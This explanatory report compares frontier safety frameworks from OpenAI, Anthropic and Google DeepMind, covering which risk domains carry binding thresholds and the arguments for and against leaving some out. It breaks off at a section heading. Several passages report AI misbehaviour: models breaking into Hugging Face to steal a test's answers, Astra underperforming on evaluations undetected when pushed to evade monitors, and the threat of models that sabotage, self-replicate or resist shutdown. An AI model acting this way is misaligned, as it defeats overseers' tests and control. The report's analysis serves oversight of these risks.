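# Risk domains left without binding thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

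## How frontier safety frameworks list dangers and attach consequences to them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one and revise it from time to time. The developer names certain dangers, called risk domains, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It describes how it tests its models for the relevant abilities and commits to some response if a model has them. For some domains, the developer describes a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop, while for others it only promises research, refers to another policy, or makes no commitment.

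In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt Responsible Scaling Policies, which are rules written in advance that tie the building of stronger models to the safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, credits METR's proposal. Anthropic published the first version of its own Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first *Preparedness Framework*, which proposed to track several categories of catastrophic risk through suites of tests. Google DeepMind released the third version of its framework in September 2025.

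### If-then commitments

These policies center on a conditional promise, often called an if-then commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will take certain protective steps before going any further. This form is useful when nobody knows when a danger will arrive. A developer need not slow down while its models are too weak to do great harm, and people who disagree about how soon that will change can still agree on the rule. In the second version of its framework, written in April 2025, OpenAI reported that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so the commitments were meant for when models became more capable.

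OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it could give a novice enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and OpenAI measures the extra help against what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. To check whether a model has reached High, OpenAI tests it on five stages of making a biological weapon: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. It also tests whether the model can work directly with relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online.

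If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet a stated standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to the public. A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent comparable to the worst known ones, or could use laboratory equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for such a model, which it had not done as of April 2025.

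### What makes a threshold binding

High and Critical are capability thresholds, meaning described levels of ability at which a framework requires something to change. A threshold concerns what a model can do, so a model can cross one even if no harm has occurred. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Thresholds vary in how much they require of the developer. A threshold is binding if crossing it obliges the developer, by its own policy or by law, to apply stated safeguards or to stop. To work in practice, a binding threshold needs a stated level, a test, a required response and someone who must act.

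A threshold has to be definite enough for people to recognise when a model reaches it, which is hard to achieve. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, in both April and July 2026. It conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold had proved difficult to put into operational terms.

Developers use tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and for each test it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's real ability. Slower and more expensive work can follow, such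 as laboratory studies or assessments by outside testers. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, not the scores alone, so close cases are open to dispute.

Because close cases are hard to judge, developers have come to look for evidence that a model has *not* reached a threshold. Since October 2024 Anthropic has required an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from its thresholds, where before it had relied on tests specified in advance. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The burden of proof determines the effect of weak tests, which favour release if a framework waits for proof of danger but caution if it requires proof of safety.

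At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk. In both companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed also run the business that would bear the cost of crossing it.

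These policies are binding only in a limited sense. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own policy, although Anthropic's board must approve any change and the company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's policy also makes an exception: the company may lower the safeguards it requires in a domain if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

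Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its whole policy. The earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and another for what it recommends that the whole industry do, and the company declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A requirement that looks strict may therefore be only a recommendation, depending on which column it is in.

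### Five ways to treat a danger

A framework can give a danger any of five statuses. Of these, a threshold with required safeguards, such as OpenAI's for biological weapons, is the strongest public commitment.

A developer can also set a threshold that triggers only reporting or recommendations. Anthropic does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later on. Anthropic commits to describing such systems' capabilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that any developer of such systems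 make a strong argument that they will not carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

Exploratory or research status is even weaker. OpenAI divides its domains into Tracked Categories, which have capability thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which are possible severe dangers that it studies but has given no threshold. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for automated AI research. A domain must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category, including that OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might occur, develop better ways to measure the ability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Research Categories include nuclear and radiological weapons,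 and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep itself running without human help.

Companies handle some dangers through policies outside their frameworks. OpenAI's framework included persuasion from the first version until the 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, bars the use of its products to manipulate political views, and the company investigates influence operations that use its products. These may be good measures, but neither sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

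Finally, a framework can set no threshold for a danger. Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows, covering known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattack. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and other research for concerns outside the framework, and it must explain in its Risk Reports how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. But the policy states no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic must do anything in particular.

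### Who covers what

The table compares the three frameworks on seven risk domains. CBRN is the usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk domain | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required safeguards, at High and Critical | Required safeguards, for known and for novel weapons | Required safeguards, at a Critical Capability Level for CBRN |
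| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Absent | Same CBRN level |
| Cyber | Required safeguards, at High and Critical | Absent | Required safeguards, at a Critical Capability Level |
| Automated AI research | Required safeguards: security controls at High, a halt at Critical | Threshold with mostly reporting and recommendations; delays depend on competitors | Required safeguards, also for large-scale internal use |
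| Misalignment and deception | Research Categories, with some duties once another domain reaches High | Threshold with reporting and recommendations | Handled through the automated research levels |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | Absent | No level of its own |
| Persuasion | Other company policies | Absent | Required safeguards, at a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation |

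Biology and chemistry are the only domains in which all three companies have a threshold with required safeguards, and even there the requirements differ in kind. Anthropic commits to maintaining a known set of protections, which it calls ASL-3: classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, a continuing search for ways around them, and security measures. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Google DeepMind instead requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, in which the company analyses in detail how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). This kind of argument is easier to adapt to a new model than a list of protections, but it is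 harder for outsiders to check and its value depends on who judges it.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN weapons development that explicitly included nuclear and radiological weapons, but the thresholds in its current policy mention only chemical and biological weapons. Also around March 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into its Research Categories, reasoning that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

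All three companies have set a threshold for automated AI research. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High in this domain triggers only security controls, whereas High in biology or cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's row is the hardest in the table to classify. The company's plan includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap describes the planned measures more fully, but Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public goals and "not hard commitments". Some duties are firmer. For example, if Anthropic significantly redacts the public version of a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of that report.

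Anthropic has also committed to delay developing such models, but only if one of two conditions holds. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. When neither condition holds, as in an ordinary close race with a careless rival, the threshold requires only reporting and Anthropic is free to continue, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

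Misalignment and deception do not fit neatly into the five statuses either. OpenAI spreads them over several Research Categories, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and undermining safeguards, where it works against the protections placed on it. None of these has its own threshold, but OpenAI attaches duties to them through thresholds in other domains. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it at large scale inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might break out of the controls that OpenAI relies on for everything else. The framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

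Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach. Flynn and colleagues describe an earlier, exploratory set of levels meant to give warning when a model starts to reason deceptively, and then add protocols on misalignment to the levels for automated research. The reasoning is that developers will probably integrate a model that can dramatically speed up AI research into their own work, where it could do damage without anyone directing it to. The company therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. In April 2026 it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

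The three companies differ most clearly on persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its list, and five months later Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, its name for AI that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in damaging ways at scale. None of the three has a threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic's first policy had one, but in October 2024 the company replaced it with a "checkpoint" that led only to further evaluation and preparation.

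OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its bar for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, far lower than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so persuasion is listed again. OpenAI divides the risks from cyber offence and CBRN into three tiers of ability each, though the CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. In both domains, the upper two tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The tiers for loss of control are exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Manipulation has no tiers, because OpenAI believes that monitoring after release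 may address it better than testing before release.

Other developers have made narrower or different choices. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, named two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and set no threshold for automated research or misalignment. OpenAI drew in part on that document for its own selection criteria. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI covered loss of control as well as malicious use. For loss of control, it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a public test of honesty. This threshold limits a model's behavior, whereas most concern its capabilities. It is easy to check but lenient.

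OpenAI's column in the table may soon be out of date. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting had already begun. In September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the Critical threshold from version 2, and no third version had appeared by early December.

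OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, hints at where the revision may go. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It reports that it is working on a framework to codify this. A rule like this would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold in a particular domain.

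## The developers' case for leaving some dangers without a threshold

OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI abilities could create new risks of severe harm. If that is right, it makes sense for a developer to prepare thoroughly for those abilities and handle everything else with lighter measures, though much depends on how the developer chooses them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It deliberately set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other safety work. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would fall short of this definition, although it would far exceed the figure of 50 deaths in the company's framework for legal compliance.

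An ability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build tests, or adopt other people's, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a believable account of how the harm would reach the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources, using the tools that existed in about 2021 and no frontier AI.
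- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or it would become inevitable because nobody had a feasible way to remedy it.

The net new criterion uses a fixed date. If OpenAI instead compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small advances might never count as new. The final criterion restricts the list to harms that leave no chance to correct them afterwards. When a harm builds slowly and people can undo it, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and make corrections, so it has less need to decide in advance what would make it stop.

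### Nuclear weapons and self-replication under the criteria

OpenAI gives general reasons for its exclusions, not a verdict on each criterion, but the reasons fit the criteria fairly closely.

A nuclear explosion is plainly severe and instantaneous. It would also be net new if a model enabled a group to build a bomb it could not otherwise have built. Plausibility is less clear. OpenAI points out that basic information about weapon design is already public, and that a bomb maker also faces physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and specialized equipment. These barriers make it harder for a better model to lead to a working bomb, but not impossible.

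Nuclear weapons fail the measurability criterion. Much of the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI's staff would struggle to write a realistic test or to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. OpenAI trains models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests how reliably the models refuse, but these tests do not measure how much help a model could give to someone who got past the refusal.

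Autonomous replication has a different problem, which is that OpenAI defines it narrowly. The full definition also requires that the model resist shutdown and commit crimes, that all this together amount to severe harm, and that the model do it without using any ability OpenAI already tracks. The last condition excludes many cases, such as a model that spreads by breaking into other people's computers, which would fall under cybersecurity. The remaining cases would be something like a model that earns money, rents servers and sustains itself without hacking anyone, yet still causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

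Such a model would be net new, since no tool from 2021 could do this, and the harm might be irremediable if nobody could find and switch off every copy. However, OpenAI considers its threat models for replication, meaning its accounts of who or what causes the harm and how, too immature for a Tracked Category. This also makes the risk hard to measure. A tester can check whether a model can open an account with a cloud provider or copy its files to a new machine, but without an agreed path from those steps to mass harm, nobody knows which score should cause alarm.

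OpenAI used to track replication as part of a wider category called Model Autonomy. When it split that category in 2025, it kept only self-improvement on the tracked list. It argued that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI abilities was a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk.

### False assurance

OpenAI does not defend the measurability criterion at length, but a good argument for it is that a threshold nobody can properly test gives false assurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its new model can replicate dangerously. Its test never raises a false alarm, but it catches a dangerous model only half the time. After a clean result, the chance is still about one in nineteen. The developer has learned little, yet it would report that the model was below the threshold in the same words it uses for domains with much better tests. Readers would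 assume the developer knew this, and staff might move on to other problems.

OpenAI has sometimes shifted the burden of proof by treating a model as dangerous unless it could rule the danger out. That approach would not work for this threshold, because without a valid test the company could never rule the danger out, and every reasonably capable model would count as dangerous. The company would then have to apply its heaviest safeguards to all of those models or stop taking the threshold seriously.

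This explains why *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which OpenAI announced the revision, describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". On this view, promising research is more honest than setting a meaningless threshold.

The argument is persuasive about the danger of a bad test, but leaving a danger out can mislead people too. A reader who sees three Tracked Categories may reasonably assume that OpenAI considers the other dangers smaller, when in some cases it has only judged them harder to measure.

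### Concentrating effort and matching safeguards to severity

In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argues for limiting its scaling policy to a few risks. The company studies many other problems, including child safety, political bias, effects on jobs, and the use of its models in cyberattacks. But it argues that extra attention to a few risks will produce more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It adds that safeguards developed for one danger often work partly against others, so the policy can also provide some protection against risks it doesn't list.

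Concentrating safety work carries a risk, because a developer can focus on the wrong things. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run and use of a model with tools. One of its unreleased models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was choosing among models and workloads rather than risk domains, but in both cases a narrower focus depends more on the developer's advance guess about where the danger lies.

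Developers also argue that they can address some harms better with usage rules and post-release monitoring. OpenAI takes this view of influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. Developers can test how persuasive a model's writing is before release, but such a test can't tell them who will use the model, through how many accounts, or whether anyone will believe the results. Investigators can often find this out by looking at real accounts. The argument is much weaker for anything a model might do by itself inside the company, as in the Hugging Face incident, where monitoring that started at release would have come too late.

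The delays and computing power that safeguards require are a further reason for a high bar. After the incident, and after early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a company had to do all this for every danger on a long list, it would have a strong incentive to weaken the safeguards, or to define the dangers so narrowly that no model ever qualified.

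But some of the cost does not grow with the number of thresholds. OpenAI uses the same monitoring system to detect unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Once it has paid for that system, adding a threshold for replication or for undermining safeguards might cost much less than adding the first one did.

Google DeepMind states the principle of proportion most directly. Flynn and colleagues write that the company designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it refined its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The company also applies safety and security measures below those levels during ordinary development. A danger without a threshold may therefore still have safeguards, but outsiders have no published threshold to check them against. Google DeepMind's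 newer Tracked Capability Levels fill part of this gap, but only in certain domains.

### How Anthropic chooses its threats

Anthropic's appendix gives criteria for choosing threat models that differ in important ways from OpenAI's. The company looks for dangers that combine high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage. Sometimes it roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. At other times it reasons informally. AI must play a clear role in the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute. Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

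Anthropic then weighs further factors, including whether work on a threat would help it prepare for other priority threats and how hard it would be to get early warning of the threat and respond in time. The harder that is, the more Anthropic thinks it should focus on prevention.

This list does not include measurability, and the point about early warning leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If a danger is hard to detect as it approaches, OpenAI has a reason to leave it without a threshold, but Anthropic has a reason to prepare for it sooner.

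OpenAI and Anthropic treat sabotage by AI models differently. OpenAI uses Research Categories partly for abilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. Anthropic weighs indirect harm by how much it contributes to other harms. It reasons that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself, making sabotage nearly as important as the other top risks. It therefore made sabotage one of its four priority threats. It also expected the work to give it early experience with problems it would face again elsewhere.

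Anthropic also included novel chemical and biological weapons, although it called this threat model inherently uncertain. In February 2026 it rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty. So a developer can apparently list a danger that it admits it does not understand well. Anthropic can do this more easily than OpenAI because crossing some of its thresholds mainly triggers reporting. A false alarm does little harm if the company only has to write a report, whereas a Critical finding at OpenAI can stop development.

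### Whether immature science is a reason to wait

The measurability criterion excludes a danger when the science is immature, which is also when people know least about how bad the danger is. A developer that waits for a reliable test may get one only after models already have the dangerous ability. OpenAI itself recognizes the general problem, writing that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened, since past experience is a poor guide to new risks.

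OpenAI took the other approach in its first framework, written in 2023. It included nuclear weapons and autonomy among the dangers to track, and it expected that tracking dangers would rapidly improve its understanding of the science. Outside testers had already tested whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear and radiological weapons or replicate itself before the model was released, as OpenAI reported to the UK AI Safety Summit. By 2025, OpenAI wanted stronger tests than these before it would attach obligations to the results. That standard is defensible, but it reflects a choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

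OpenAI does not apply its measurability criterion evenly. It tracks biological and chemical weapons as one category, prioritizes biological tests, and uses them to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for the whole category. The binding threshold for chemical weapons therefore rests largely on biological tests. The criterion's wording also allows OpenAI to adopt tests built by others. Government scientists with security clearances could in principle build one for nuclear weapons, and OpenAI says it will work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

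The tests in the tracked domains are also open to dispute. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI's policy contains very little about the tests and judged those described in its reports on individual models to be of mixed quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, though OpenAI had not shown that Astra does this unprompted. A model with this skill could distort a test of biology or hacking as easily as a test of replication, so a domain that was measurable in 2025 may not stay measurable.

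There are also options between a precise threshold and no threshold. For sandbagging, one potential response OpenAI lists is to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true capabilities. A developer could treat replication the same way and require basic safeguards for any highly autonomous model until someone produces a better test. This would be crude and would sometimes burden harmless models, which is the developers' main objection. The objection is stronger the more burdensome the basic safeguards are.

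### Whether Research Categories lead to promotion

Developers respond that a danger without a threshold can later be moved into a category that has one. OpenAI says it is working now to prepare for future risks in its Research Categories, and that it may turn these into Tracked Categories. It promises to review the findings on each category periodically. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend a change. For replication, the only potential response OpenAI lists is converting it into a Tracked Category.

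None of the five Research Categories had made this move by early December 2026, nearly twenty months after OpenAI created them. The legal compliance framework of May 2026 repeated the 2025 argument about nuclear weapons almost word for word. Its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures, but OpenAI still treats that part as exploratory. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

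Twenty months is not very long for difficult research, and the lack of promotions does not prove that OpenAI neglected the work. But the policy does not set a deadline for a review, describe what evidence would be enough, or set a consequence if the research stalls. Expectations without dates can slip, as happened with the framework itself. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity first, as OpenAI announced in September 2026.

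It is also not certain who is doing the research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

OpenAI has already introduced some of the protections that promotion might have brought. Because of Astra's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and it monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups safeguards by stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. Such safeguards could limit replication or sabotage even if neither ever gets a threshold, but they do not specify what level of either ability would oblige OpenAI to stop.

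## The critics' case that the choice of dangers keeps models clear of the lines

A developer reports no crossing under its framework when the model's measured ability is below the threshold for every danger on the developer's list. The developer can avoid a crossing by holding back from building more capable models, but also by shortening the list or raising the thresholds, which makes no model safer. Suppose a developer's newest model is above the threshold for one of four listed dangers. If the developer drops that danger, or raises its threshold to just above the model's measured ability, the next report will show no crossings, just as it would if the model had never had the ability.

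Critics accuse developers of choosing which dangers to cover in a way that keeps their models from crossing the thresholds. This can be true even if the developers' reasons are good. If OpenAI drops a danger because nobody can test for it, the danger is just as absent from the report as if OpenAI had dropped it to avoid an embarrassing result.

### Five ways to stay below every threshold

A developer can change the list or the thresholds in five ways:

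- Leave a danger out. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, when its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).
- Demote a danger to research, as OpenAI did with autonomous replication.
- Set the threshold very high. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by speeding up progress fivefold, but only if the speed-up lasts for several months.
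- Word the threshold so that nobody can test it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to exploits "of all severity levels" without explaining what would count.
- Rewrite the threshold as models approach it, as Anthropic did twice in 2026 for automated AI research.

Persuasion is a weaker example than it looks, because OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to release models rated Medium, so removing the category did not spare any existing model a safeguard. But OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium grades, leaving only High and Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), agreed that the lower grades had triggered nothing, but he missed them because they had let people see a model getting closer to danger. A model just below High now gets the same result as one far below it.

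The wording became a practical problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, asked several safety advocates whether the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, thought that on a plain reading they had. He conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer at the time, but in August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High and not Critical. Outsiders can object to that judgement, but the wording is too loose for them to show that it is wrong.

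A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and decide that a particular model falls outside it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a starker case at xAI. A week after setting its 50% limit on lying, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI kept the limit in place but argued that it did not apply to a model designed for coding.

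### A strong claim and a weaker one

The critics' charge could mean that developers have chosen their dangers and thresholds so that current models stay below every threshold. It could also mean, more weakly, that thresholds bind only where the developer can afford the safeguards. Both claims are about how frameworks work in practice, and either could be true even if everyone at the company acted in good faith.

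One declared crossing that led to new safeguards would refute the strong claim, and OpenAI has declared several. By February 2026 it was treating its recent models as High in biology. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A company trying to avoid every threshold would have used that uncertainty to rate the model below High. Then in September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The strong claim fitted the facts better in April 2025, when OpenAI believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. The claim could still be right about a single domain.

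The weaker claim predicts that developers will readily declare a threshold crossed when they have already built the required response, such as filters that block dangerous requests. When the response is a long halt, they will be slow to declare the crossing or will dispute it. The claim also predicts that most rewrites will affect the thresholds that require such a halt. The best evidence against it would be a developer that promptly declared one of these thresholds crossed and carried out the halt.

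Some of the best evidence for the weaker claim comes from Anthropic. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the company's 2026 policy rewrite, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic used this point to justify loosening its policy, which gave it some motive to stress the problem, but this is still an unusual admission for a company to make about its own safety rules.

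A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also supports the weaker claim. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of lacking the misalignment safeguards that its framework appeared to require for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and called its wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Long-range autonomy is one of the Research Categories, so it has no threshold, and Gallagher reports that OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate it. On OpenAI's reading, a required safeguard in a tracked domain therefore depended on an ability that the company could not properly measure.

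Gallagher also reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording perfectly clear. But OpenAI probably did not invent the ambiguity to get out of trouble, because Zach Stein-Perlman had noticed it ten months earlier. He wrote in his review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

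Astra is the best evidence against the critics' case. OpenAI paused some of its training, held back its largest planned run, and wrote in August that a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. These were real setbacks. However, OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face breach as well as to the threshold, and doing nothing after a public security failure would have hurt the company. It's hard to know how much of this it would have done in response to a test result alone.

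The weaker claim needs a limit, because otherwise no evidence could count against it. Whatever setback a developer accepts, a critic could say that it must have been tolerable. Critics could test the claim better by naming a setback in advance, such as a six-month delay to a company's main model, and then checking whether any threshold ever causes it.

### Dangers that nobody has spelled out

Mowshowitz has a deeper objection, which would apply even if OpenAI enforced every threshold perfectly. OpenAI's criteria cover only threats that can be laid out in detail. He thinks defending only against those is "doomed", especially when the danger is a model acting independently, because a system more capable than the people guarding against it could find a route they had not considered. He therefore objected to the demotion of autonomous replication and rejected OpenAI's argument that the threat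 was too immature to track.

OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the revision removed. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it, arguing that OpenAI's new method amounts to updating the framework once an unknown danger becomes known, which defeats the purpose of preparing for it. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because, in his view, the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

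Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument about thresholds, because nobody can say when a model has crossed one for an unspecified danger. But Mowshowitz gives a good reason not to treat a clean result on every listed danger as proof that a model is safe.

Mowshowitz developed this point in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August report. Anthropic described eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, and argued that each was unlikely or that the company would catch it. Mowshowitz compared the list to the test data for a machine learning system. A good score is informative only if the developer kept the test examples separate and did not tune the system to handle them. Anthropic had thought hard about these eight routes, so its success with them reveals less about a route it hadn't considered. The comparison isn't exact, because some safeguards,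 such as monitoring and isolation, work against many routes at once. It applies best to arguments that rule out dangers one by one.

He also thought it odd that Anthropic still left cyber risks out of its core threats. He understood the company's reasoning that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought it had to deal with them in practice.

### What the critics thought of OpenAI's 2025 revision

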